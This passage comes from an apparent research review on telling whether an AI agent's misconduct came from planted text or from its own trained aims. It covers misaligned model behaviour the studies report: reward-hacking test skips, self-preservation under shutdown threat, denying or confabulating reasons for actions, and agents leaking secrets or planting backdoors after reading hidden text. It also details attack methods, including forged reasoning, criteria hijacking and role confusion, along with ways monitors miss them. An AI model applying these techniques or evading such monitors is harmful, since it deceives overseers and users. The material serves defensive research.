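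In October 2026, Jia and colleagues found GPT-4o much less useful as a monitor for prompt injection. They replayed AgentDojo episodes up to the point where the agent first read the planted instruction, then reran the rest several times. Some runs complied and others resisted, despite starting from the same context. They then showed monitors only the beginning of the agent's reasoning. On banking tasks, with 30% of the reasoning visible, GPT-4o ranked complying runs above resisting ones about as well as chance. By rerunning the agent from the same partial reasoning, the researchers estimated that a monitor could have correctly ranked at least 78% of pairs of one complying and one resisting run. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and a version of DeepSeek that reasons before answering usually came close to the best achievable scores.

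These results show that a monitor's success with one kind of misconduct may not carry over to another. GPT-4o mostly recognised risky situations but was poor at predicting which runs would go wrong. The results don't overturn the 95% figure, because predicting an act from unfinished reasoning is harder than spotting one in a complete transcript.

The reruns also showed that the reasoning helped to produce the act. When Jia and colleagues restarted the agent from the first 30% of its reasoning, it reached the original outcome in 73% of cases. With the first 70%, it did so in 84%. For Qwen3-8B, the main agent in the study, reruns from the same context had different outcomes in 28% of cases when it reasoned before acting and in 7% when it didn't. A planted instruction can therefore make a harmful act more likely, while the outcome still depends heavily on what the model happens to write next.

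### Planted cues that models hide, resist or admit

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (November 2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues tested whether models acknowledge planted cues and whether a monitor notices them. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, and added eight kinds of cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cues included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, a metadata field containing it, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. One language model judged whether the reasoning or the final response acknowledged the cue, and another, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, looked for misconduct.

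Depending on the model's size, about 20% to 27% of answers switched to the cued option. The monitor missed few of these but raised many false alarms. For Qwen3-14B, the reported rate of missed misconduct was 2.3% and the rate of "over-sensitivity" was 54.7%. Over-sensitivity means flagging a response in which the model kept its original answer.

The 54.7% is a rough estimate because Yang and colleagues multiplied the share of responses the monitor flagged by the share of answers the model kept. This works only if the two are independent, but a useful monitor should flag changed answers more often than unchanged ones. If a model keeps 80 answers out of 100 and the monitor flags 60 responses, the formula gives 48%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Some flags on unchanged answers may also have been correct, because the prompt covered any misconduct, including guessing an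 answer and inventing a derivation for it.

The individual errors reveal more about the cause. In one case, the model's own analysis gave B and the metadata gave C. The model reasoned that the metadata might be wrong and kept B, but the monitor flagged it for relying on the metadata. In another case, the prompt contained planted code that accepted only C. The model correctly answered D, but the monitor treated the planted code as an authority and flagged the answer for conflicting with the "implicit answer key".

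The monitor also made the opposite mistake. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a model openly used a metadata cue to choose its answer, and the monitor explained this away as a reasonable use of the information the model had been given. They don't report how often the monitor dismissed honest admissions like this one.

Their use of the word "scheming" could also lead an investigator who saw only that label to look for a hidden aim. They apply it to answers that a cue changed without the model admitting it, and report an average rate of 16% for Qwen3-14B. But the experimenters planted every cue, so these were induced errors that the model didn't disclose. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses embedded hints to trigger the misconduct that a GPT-5 judge must detect. This is a practical way to get test cases, but the resulting scores provide little evidence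 of how well a monitor detects aims that arise without a hint.

Yang and colleagues also designed a more detailed report for monitors, with a field for the "drivers" of each fault. There, the monitor briefly describes the heuristic or pattern behind the behaviour, which comes close to identifying its cause. But a monitor could write "Copied the answer from the metadata" without saying who wrote the metadata.

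### Signs in the text that could separate the causes

An investigator might look in the reasoning for a named document, a sudden change of aim, an aim that recurs across unrelated tasks, or thoughts about being watched. Researchers have measured how often some of these signs appear. Calculating the ratio of probabilities requires comparing how often they appear in induced reasoning with how often they appear in the model's own deception, and no published study seems to have done this.

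**A named document** is the most practical sign, because someone can remove the document and rerun the agent. Agents in the memory-poisoning experiment usually cited the planted policy, but Jia and colleagues found that agents often discuss a planted instruction and then ignore it. When reruns of a banking task had different outcomes, most of the runs that complied with the instruction mentioned it early, but so did nearly half of those that resisted.

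Agents can also comply without mentioning the document. Jia and colleagues examined 15 runs in which the agent was already committed to complying but strong monitors had rated compliance as unlikely. In nine of them, the agent's reasoning up to that point never referred to the planted instruction. A misaligned agent might also cite a genuine document as an excuse, and nobody appears to have measured how often that happens.

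Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring sudden changes of aim in the chain of thought. Three annotators examined 2,429 faulty chains, some containing natural mistakes and the rest produced by four attacks. They marked the first error in each chain and assigned it to one of six types. Natural mistakes were mostly errors of logic or arithmetic. "Goal deviation", in which the reasoning drifts away from the question, was uncommon among them but accounted for almost all the errors under one attack.

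| Attack | What the attacker adds | Most common first error |
|---|---|---|
| BadChain | Corrupted worked examples in the prompt | Goal deviation, 91.7% |
| Preemptive Answer | A wrong answer, before the model starts reasoning | Premature conclusion, 67.0% |
| OverThink | Misleading paragraphs of context | Misinterpretation, 76.5% |
| Deadlock | Specially crafted token embeddings | Reasoning loop, 56.2% |

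A monitor that looked for a change of aim would therefore pick out BadChain but miss most cases of the other three. Wang and colleagues warn that such errors can also occur naturally. Their monitor recognised the types fairly well, finding the first faulty step in 92% of 600 test chains and naming the right type in 87%. But the study compared attacks only with honest mistakes. It didn't include a model with an aim of its own, which might also depart abruptly from the user's question.

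If an agent pursues the same unwanted aim in unrelated tasks, no single document is likely to explain it. The test-skipping tricks at OpenAI followed this pattern. But a poisoned memory or a badly written system prompt can also affect an agent across tasks. To rule these out, an investigator has to compare sessions that share only the model, which is the clean-context half of the working test. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time can't make this comparison.

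An agent that considers whether anyone will notice its actions seems to have something to hide. Baker and colleagues tried a second monitor that looked for signs that the model knew it was in training or under evaluation. It flagged only a few hundred samples over the whole training run. Most were false alarms, often because the model had written something like "As chatgpt, I need to".

A model can also suspect that it is being tested when the cause of its behavior is external. In one run that Jia and colleagues describe, a planted instruction told a banking agent to change the user's password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had mentioned neither the password nor the instruction, and was speculating that the user's unclear message might be a test. It then changed the password. All the monitors that read this reasoning rated compliance with the instruction as very unlikely, and an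 investigator who read it afterwards might well have suspected the model of behaving differently under observation.

### Planted criteria and an unchanged task

A monitor that looks for a change in the model's aim will miss an attack that leaves the aim alone. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, January 2026) describes an attack that instead changes the standards a model applies to its task. An ordinary injection might order a spam filter to mark an email as safe, whereas this attack might state that only emails with active links count as spam. The model still tries to catch spam, but because it applies the new rule, it lets through a fraudulent email that has no link.

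To build the attack, the researchers have a language model read labelled examples and list reasons for each label. They group these reasons into 20 typical criteria and pick some that the target spam email does not meet. They then write a passage that presents the chosen criteria as the official rules, checks the email against them, and concludes that it is legitimate. The attacker adds this passage to the email and does not change the operator's instructions.

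In tests on spam, toxic comments and negative reviews, the attack reversed 94% to 96% of the decisions that Gemma-3-27B had previously got right. Without the forged reasoning, the false rules reversed only 46% to 58%, so the reasoning accounted for much of the attack's effect.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model was still following its operator. They added four small instructions to the operator's prompt for the spam task, such as a request to answer in a particular format. Under their attack, Gemma obeyed three of the four about 98% of the time. It obeyed the other 76% of the time, compared with 69% without an attack. Under older attacks that try to replace the task, it obeyed each instruction at most 49% of the time.

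A monitor that looks for a changed goal compares the aim in the reasoning with the user's request, and here the two match throughout. The model reasons that it must identify spam, that spam contains links, that this email contains none, and that the email is therefore safe. Each step follows from the one before, but a premise is wrong. To catch the error, a monitor would need to know the operator's real criteria or check where each rule came from.

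Liu and colleagues did not test a chain-of-thought monitor, so it is a prediction that one would fail here. They did test two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to ignore instructions found in data. The attack still reversed 47% to 59% of correct decisions under StruQ and 15% to 55% under SecAlign. Most of the older attacks succeeded far less often, though one reached 85% on spam under SecAlign. A measurement of the model's attention still separated attacked inputs from clean ones, so an attack that leaves the stated aim intact may be visible inside the model.

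This kind of attack is easy to mistake for poor judgement by the model. Models often make up criteria before classifying something, so an unfamiliar rule in the reasoning doesn't prove that someone planted it. In the bid file case, the hidden sentences could have said that outside consultants count as staff during an acquisition. The agent would then send the file while sincerely reasoning about confidentiality, and its chain of thought would look like that of a careful agent with a mistaken idea of company policy. To trace the rule to its source, an investigator would have to search the folder.

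### Monitors that name a source

A few monitors from 2026 identify the source of a risk. The most developed are the AgentDoG models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The original *AgentDoG* (January 2026) reads a complete record of an agent's work, which can include its reasoning, and checks whether anything in it was unsafe. If so, it also identifies the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm.

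*AgentDoG* lists eight possible sources. Two concern the user's input, two concern what the agent observes (including indirect prompt injection), and three concern tools. The last, "Inherent Agent or LLM Failures", covers everything internal: hallucination, flawed reasoning, choosing the wrong tool, and misalignment with the task. *AgentDoG* can therefore separate a planted instruction from an internal failure, but it gives a model's deception the same source label as a factual error.

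The training data limit what the source label can mean. The developers first chose a source, a failure and a harm, then had language models write a story to fit, with simulated tools and a simulated agent. They produced more than 100,000 records and kept about 52% after quality checks. One check required the risk to appear in the labelled channel, so the checks favoured records in which the source was visible. The test set came from the same process, with labels from four language models and some human review. A correct answer therefore means that the monitor agreed with these labels. Nobody removed the planted text from an unsafe run to see whether the agent would have misbehaved anyway.

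*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) asks the monitor to "trace the causal chain" back to the user, the environment, the tools or the agent's own reasoning, but allows only one answer. A single answer can't describe a case in which the agent already leaks 30% of the time and planted text raises the rate to 90%. *StepGuard* (2026) separates the source of a risk from the agent's conduct, so it can report that the context contained malicious intent while the agent acted safely. It therefore doesn't treat every agent that encounters an attack as compromised, but it also doesn't identify the cause of a bad action.

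Other schemes have no clear category for deception that comes from training. *JANUS* (2026) sorts its training examples by whether the risk began with the user, the environment or the agent. Its agent category covers unsafe handling of vague or imperfect instructions, which is closer to carelessness than to a hidden aim. The benchmark *ATBench* (2026) includes internal failures that occur "without external interference", but describes them as flawed reasoning, planning or choice of action.

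*AgentDoG2* (November 2026) comes closest to the distinction an investigator needs. It expands the list to 18 sources and separates "covert goal manipulation", in which an attacker redirects the agent, from "loss of control", in which the agent exceeds its limits or misreports its work without any attack. The planted leak of the bid file would fall under covert goal manipulation and the trained leak under loss of control. The benchmark's 1,000 records average 49 tool calls each, long enough for a planted instruction to take effect many steps after the agent reads it.

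*AgentDoG2*'s treatment of pressure is harder to defend. It counts self-preservation under threat of shutdown, and evasion prompted by cues about oversight, as results of manipulation by an attacker. Yet in *From 8B to Frontier*, models responded very differently to similar pressure. An attacker may well have created the pressure in a particular case, but a label that names only the attacker hides the differences between models.

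## Whether a model can tell planted text from its own reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought relies on the agent to name its sources there, and an investigator who later asks the agent why it acted relies on it to name them in its answer. Both methods work only if the model keeps track of which text it wrote. If the agent with the bid file mistook the consultant's hidden sentences for its own conclusions, it would present them as conclusions in both its reasoning and its later explanation, and neither would be reliable evidence of what caused its action.

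### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues built their role classifier, which they call a role probe, to check whether a model's internal state follows the role tags. In real conversations, each tag tends to appear with certain wording, so a classifier could learn the wording and ignore the tags. To prevent this, they trained the probe on identical passages under different tags.

For each model, Ye and colleagues used 250 passages and five roles: system prompt, user, reasoning, final answer and tool output. They also added filler text so that the role could not be inferred from position.

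For any token, this role probe gives a probability for each role. The probability of the reasoning role is the token's "CoTness":

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning role | h_t)

Here h_t is the model's activations at token t. Userness and Toolness are the corresponding probabilities for the user and tool roles. Anyone with access to the activations can compute these numbers without asking the model anything.

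The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with the small open model gpt-oss-20b. Under the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and the user's messages 3%. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user's tag, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, so its response to the wording means that the model represents tags and wording in much the same way.

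Those percentages come from one conversation with one model. A broader test used 200 conversations and four models, and put all the text under the tool tag. Users' messages still scored 76% to 88% on Userness, and the models' own answers still scored 85% to 98% as answers. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger models might separate roles better.

A passage's position also affects its role-probe score. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context registered as system prompt regardless of its tag, while a real system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored only about 5% on that role. An investigator using a role probe would need to compare a suspect passage with ordinary text at the same position.

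### Reasoning style and obedience

To test whether this confusion changes behaviour, Ye and colleagues forged reasoning in the target model's style and attached it to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Six OpenAI models that refused nearly all the plain requests complied with about 60% of those with forged reasoning attached. Absurd reasons for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 63%.

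The forgeries' style mattered a great deal. When another model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the average CoTness of the forged text fell from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68% in the same test, so the probe scored the original forgeries higher than the real reasoning.

Smaller changes had partial effects. Smoothing out the clipped, fragmentary syntax cut the success rate from 61% to 26%, and replacing one stock phrase cut it to 42%. The paper attributes these figures to gpt-oss-20b alone, but 61% matches the average for all six models, and the main results put gpt-oss-20b above 80%. This discrepancy makes the size of the effect in any one model less clear than its direction.

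Ye and colleagues then checked whether the probe's reading before the model generates anything predicts what the model will do. They sorted 626 forgeries into groups by CoTness, and the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Half the forgeries were original and half were rewritten, so part of that trend reflects the difference between the two sets.

A second experiment avoids this problem. It again used the agent that summarises web pages, with a command to upload secrets hidden in the page but no forged reasoning. The researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Because the command imitated a user's request, they measured its Userness instead of its CoTness. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Some of the surrounding texts declared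 that the command came from the user, which might have made them more effective for reasons other than Userness. But Userness predicted success even among texts that declared the same role. In the researchers' regression, an extra ten percentage points of Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

This is good evidence, though not proof, that role confusion helps planted text work. Ye and colleagues changed the words and found that the activations changed too, but they did not alter the role signal directly while keeping the words the same. The rewritten forgeries might therefore have failed for some other reason, though probably not because their arguments were weaker, since the absurd arguments worked so well.

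### Planted text in the target's own voice

In November 2026, Illendula and colleagues tested a closer imitation on two large open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. Across 1,200 runs, an agent summarised a business document containing hidden text. An attack counted as successful only if the agent opened a connection that exposed secrets on its machine or published a backdoor in a code project on an internal server.

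The hidden text was the target model's own reasoning about the harmful task, the other model's reasoning, or a statement of the task as a user might write it. The table gives results for the versions in which typed markers also labelled the text as reasoning. Each cell gives the connection task result first and the backdoor task result second.

| Voice of the hidden text | MiniMax-M2.5: attack succeeded | MiniMax-M2.5: final answer silent about the text | GLM-5.2: attack succeeded | GLM-5.2: final answer silent about the text |
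|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own | 42%, 50% | 71%, 68% | 16%, 0% | 100%, 90% |
| The other model's | 20%, 14% | 80%, 77% | 0%, 2% | 92%, 86% |
| A user's | 0%, 0% | 2%, 2% | 0%, 0% | 18%, 4% |

Text in the user's voice never succeeded, with or without markers, even though the requested actions were the same. MiniMax-M2.5 often obeyed text in GLM's voice, but GLM-5.2 rarely obeyed text in its own voice and almost never obeyed text in MiniMax's.

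Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voice. Text taken from a model's own reasoning also contains that model's plan for the task, which may be easier for it to continue. The rewriting experiment by Ye and colleagues is better evidence about style because it kept the argument the same.

The markers had a large effect on MiniMax-M2.5. Without them, success with its own voice fell to 8% and 10%. This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that wording outweighs tags, because they tested real tags that conflicted with the text's style, whereas the markers here were part of the attacker's text and matched its style. In a simpler test with three other models, the same markers more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash, from 3.8% to 13.4%, and made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A result from one model therefore doesn't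 reliably predict whether another would mistake a passage for its own reasoning.

The count of silent answers includes runs in which the attack failed. In the connection task, GLM-5.2 never mentioned the planted text in its own voice, yet it carried out the attack in only 16% of runs. In the other 84%, it neither completed the attack nor told the user about the text. A final answer with no sign of the attack therefore doesn't show that the context was free of planted text, and text that the model doesn't mention may have had no effect.

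Noticing an attack didn't always prevent harm either. In the simpler test, which asked models to protect customer records, some models wrote that the message looked suspicious and that they were probably under attack, but still revealed the records in their reasoning.

### Asking the model for its reasons

An investigator can also ask the agent directly. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, the study that made DeepSeek-R1 omit Abraham Lincoln from a list, went on to do this on a large scale. It used 50 requests for lists, each with one item that DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models included more than 99% of the time, such as Albert Einstein in a list of great scientists. The experimenters inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to omit the item, which then appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the reason. They then asked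 the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

The three models acknowledged the inserted reason in 1%, 5% and 18% of their answers when it was extreme, such as hatred of humans, and in 14%, 35% and 71% when it was plausible. In the other answers they made up reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

Even when models acknowledged the inserted text, they mistook it for their own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* counted an answer as disclosure only if the model repeated the inserted reason and attributed it to its own decision. In one such answer, the model apologised for putting a "highly unprofessional" instruction in its private reasoning, though the experimenters had written it. An investigator who didn't know about the insertion would probably read this as a confession and blame the model's training.

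The models did better when the sentence appeared elsewhere. When the experimenters put the Lincoln sentence in the user's message, the model said that the user wanted Lincoln left out. When they put it in the system prompt, the model described it as something in "the assistant's think section". So models can use location to judge who wrote a passage. A forged passage in a document tests whether they still do so when its style doesn't match its location, and the role probes suggest that they often go by style instead.

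### Whether a word was intended

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can distinguish words they meant to say from words someone else put in their responses. The experimenter showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word such as "bread" (a prefill). When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that the word was an accident.

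Lindsey then reran the same conversation, but added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. The model now often accepted the word as intended and made up an explanation for why it had come to mind. To control for the effect of interference itself, Lindsey also tried adding the pattern for a different word. Adding the "bread" pattern after the prefill, while the model read the follow-up question, did not have the same effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, not just on rereading the conversation. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

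G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar mechanism in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. When asked to think of a food, this model largely settles on one before writing its first word. The researchers started its answer with a different food, haggis, and asked whether someone had prefilled the answer. The model usually reported correctly that someone had. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those from a question about haggis. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported a prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterward, it fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The opposite swap made the model report that answers it had written itself were prefilled.

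When a model says whether it wrote a piece of text, it can therefore be relying on a stored record of what it was about to write. The same experiments show that changing this record changes the model's answer, so the model can be misled about what it wrote.

However, even a perfect memory for intentions would not show what caused the bid file leak. In the planted version, the model wrote the email itself after reading sentences that gave it the idea, whereas in a prefill someone else writes the model's words. By the time it acted, the model presumably had a stored intention to send the file, just as it would in the trained version. If an investigator asked whether it had meant to send the email, "yes" would be the correct answer in both cases. The investigator needs to know where the intention came from, which a prefill test doesn't measure.

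### Edits that models overlook or disown

Two studies from June 2026 tested whether models notice when someone has changed their earlier output. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four open reasoning models their own reasoning on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, after altering half of it. The alterations included adding an irrelevant step, deleting the second half, and replacing the whole chain with another model's. The models were at chance at detecting changes without a warning, and usually only slightly better than chance when the prompt warned that changes were possible.

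The models did no better on their own reasoning than on reasoning from other models. This suggests that they were looking for oddities in the text, as any careful reader could, rather than drawing on knowledge of what they had written. When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had added an irrelevant step and asked them to find it, the models succeeded between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step. In a further test, the added step was on topic, as an attacker's text would normally be, but did not follow from the rest, and detection fell well below chance.

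Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some commercial models were better at detecting planted text. They chose harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters, then prefilled text arguing for the opposite choice and asked the model whether anyone had inserted content into its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched answer. Under the most favourable questioning, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. That version of the test was partly artificial because outsiders cannot edit Claude's hidden reasoning, so the researchers had to imitate it in the visible answer.

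Models also often resisted an insertion without identifying it. In about a quarter of cases where text was inserted into its reasoning or an earlier answer, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. Differences in style mainly affected whether a model flagged a passage, while conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it changed course. An agent may therefore abandon a planted plan without being able to say where it came from, or correctly flag a passage and still follow it.

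The results most relevant to incidents come from transcripts of misconduct. Wang and colleagues gave models conversations in which the assistant had already done something seriously wrong, and asked whether they had written those turns. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly denied it for 88% of the transcripts. But the researchers had no genuine transcripts of the same model doing such things, so they couldn't measure how often it would deny its own misconduct. That missing number determines how much a denial is worth:

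odds of tampering after a denial = odds before × 0.88 / P(denial | the model wrote it)

If the model would also deny 80% of its own misconduct, the ratio is only 1.1, and the denial is almost worthless as evidence.

There are reasons to expect a high figure. On transcripts of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model were more likely to claim work that had succeeded than work that had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all the transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. Some correct answers were due to hidden formatting marks that the testing software had left in GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these as a sign that it hadn't written the messages, and removing the marks changed the results substantially. Incidents nearly always involve failure or misconduct, so an investigator would be asking models to claim the kind of work they seem most inclined to disown.

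Models also rarely mention planted text unprompted. When Wang and colleagues replaced an assistant's turn in an ordinary conversation and asked the model to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the change, and they seldom did. Warning models about prefills helped them detect prefills but also led them to disown more of their own text.

### Noticing something odd without knowing its source

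In Lindsey's best-known result, the "injected thoughts" are patterns that an experimenter adds directly to a model's activations, not text that imitates reasoning. After the procedure was explained to it, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the added concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the interference. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

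Other researchers have reproduced the detection result in open models, but they disagree about what it means. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models could tell that something had happened but usually made up what it was. The most common wrong guess from both was "apple". *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive. It found that frontier models know some things about their own behaviour that an outside observer doesn't, though this knowledge doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

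The most important criticism for diagnosis, made in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), is that a model could score well in Lindsey's design just by noticing that its state was unusual, because every trial was either normal or tampered with. The researchers added a third kind of trial, in which they used a prompt to push the model towards a concept without altering its activations. Four open models often reported these trials as tampering, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting anomalies in general, not interference with their internal states.

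This is close to the distinction an investigator needs, between an influence that came through the context and one that didn't. A model that can report only that something is odd can't make that distinction. If the agent with the bid file said its urge to send the file felt out of place, the cause could be a planted sentence or a trained habit that conflicted with the operator's instructions.

The ability might improve. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which light retraining raised models' detection of patterns added to their activations to as much as 95.5%, and their naming of unfamiliar concepts to 71.2%. But that retraining taught models to recognise a laboratory intervention that alters activations from outside, whereas planted text changes them in the same way as any other text the model reads.

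### Measuring what the model doesn't report

The probe that detects role confusion could also help an investigator, without requiring the agent to remember or admit anything. The log records which channel a passage came through, and the probe estimates which role the model gave it. In 100 attacks on agents, forged reasoning inside web pages averaged 84% CoTness and only 11% Toolness. If a few sentences in the consultant's document had similar scores, they would stand out from the figures around them, and the investigator would know what to remove first in a rerun.

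Ye and colleagues leave open whether such mismatches could flag attacks in practice. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), an early attempt, had mixed results. It adapted the role probes to a Qwen and a Gemma model and measured how strongly suspect passages in user messages registered as system prompt. The reported AUROCs for separating these passages from harmless ones built from the same templates ranged from 0.63, which is not much better than guessing, to 0.82.

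False alarms are likely wherever harmless text sounds like reasoning. An agent's working notes from an earlier session would probably score high on CoTness when the agent retrieved them from memory, and the high score would be correct if the agent wrote them. Misses are also likely, because many attacks don't imitate reasoning. The poisoned policy documents in the memory experiment worked by looking like company rules, which should not raise their CoTness. An investigator can therefore treat a clear mismatch as something to test, but can conclude little from the lack of one. Computing the scores also requires the model's activations, which for most commercial models only the developer can see.

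CoTness also may not measure whether a model believes it wrote the text. Ye and colleagues write that the model mistakes the forgery for its own thoughts, but they did not ask the models who had written it. The probe shows that text that sounds like reasoning and text tagged as reasoning produce similar activations. The model could still hold separate information about authorship that this probe doesn't detect.

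G. and Lindsey found evidence of such information. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token and high when many tokens seem possible:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token the model could produce next, and p is the probability it gives to each. Five models read answers to the same 20 questions, written by themselves and by one another, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The effect also appeared not to influence what a model said about who wrote the text. When G. and Lindsey split the change that had reversed the prefill reports into two parts, the part related to entropy and surprise did not change the reports, and the rest reproduced the full reversal.

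*Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise looked in a model's output probabilities for traces of detection that its answers might not show, and found them in Qwen-32B. It is still unknown whether those traces would distinguish tampering with activations from a suggestive prompt.

In principle, the two measurements could complement each other. A forgery might sound like reasoning, and so have high CoTness, yet still raise the model's entropy because the model gave its exact wording a low probability. But the comparison texts in the entropy study were ordinary answers from other models, not deliberate imitations, and text copied from the target's own reasoning might well pass both tests. G. and Lindsey also caution that they didn't study agents, whose contexts constantly alternate between their own words and outside material.

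Both measurements apply to the planted passage itself. When an agent reads the passage and restates the idea in its own words, the restatement is the model's own output and should be measured as such, wherever the idea came from. The agent's sentence about saving a day by sending the bid file now could have the same CoTness and low entropy in the planted version as in the trained one.

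## Probes for injected text and probes for deception

Two other families of probe seem better suited than role probes to finding a cause. Injection probes test for signs that an agent has just read planted instructions, and deception probes test for signs that it is lying. In the bid file case, injection probes should respond to the planted version and deception probes to the trained version. Both kinds have reached AUROCs above 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) But these scores depend heavily on which examples the researchers compared.

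### How examples decide what a probe measures

For every token it processes, each layer of a language model produces a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. A linear probe takes one such vector, h, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researcher supplies vectors labelled y = 1 (for example, "injection") or y = 0 ("no injection"), and an algorithm adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss:

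loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Confident mistakes produce the largest loss. Giving a harmless example a 0.99 probability of being harmful produces a loss of 4.6, while giving it 0.5 produces a loss of 0.69. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

Because these formulas don't refer to injection or deception, training finds whatever pattern separates the two groups of vectors. If every injected example comes from late in a conversation and every harmless one from early on, the probe can score well by detecting how late the text appears. The two groups should therefore differ only in the property of interest, which is hard to arrange.

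### Injection probes and the shape of a conversation

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They ran the models as agents on AgentDojo and read the activations just before each agent turn. They labeled a turn positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. The best probe for each model reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training. The researchers chose the best layer using the same test data, which slightly inflates these figures.

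When Qwen3-8B processed transcripts from other agents, a probe on its activations detected injections about as well as probes built on those agents. An investigator could therefore use a small open model to screen a closed model's transcripts. But the result also suggests that the probe mostly measures a property of the text and reveals little about how the agent reacted to it.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a more basic problem with the standard test. Its negative examples are other moments from attacked runs, before the injection arrived or some time after it. Positive and negative examples therefore also differ in their place in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing position and length, such as the step number and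 the length of the latest tool output. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using activations or text.

Dong and colleagues had looked for shortcuts of this kind. With more training data, the gap between a probe's scores on training and unseen cases narrowed, which they took as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. But this check can't reveal a shortcut that works in both sets, and AgentDojo's injections may provide some because they arrive at predictable moments and usually add text.

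Kale and Vishwanath made a fairer test by pairing each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. This applies the first comparison in the working test of cause to activations instead of behaviour. They also wrote look-alikes, which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Across six open models, the standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 in the standard test to 0.87 against clean twins. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

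Adding such matched examples to the training data, without changing the type of classifier, cut false alarms on injection-free conversations from 41–80%, depending on the model, to 4–27%. False alarms on look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. These results are for applications included in the training data. In new applications, the improved probe raised few false alarms but missed more attacks.

The table shows what this means for an investigator checking a document for an injection. The first two columns of figures give medians for plain-prose attacks and for clean twins. Plain-prose attacks are the closest to the hidden sentences in the bid file folder. The last two columns, calculated from those medians, give the approximate factor by which a reading changes the odds that an injection is present.

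| Probe and setting | Attacks flagged | Clean twins flagged | Odds after an alarm | Odds after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, familiar application | 98% | 80% | × 1.2 | × 0.10 |
| Matched training, familiar application | 96% | 17% | × 5.6 | × 0.05 |
| Standard, new application | 95% | 70% | × 1.4 | × 0.17 |
| Matched training, new application | 58% | 6% | × 9.7 | × 0.45 |

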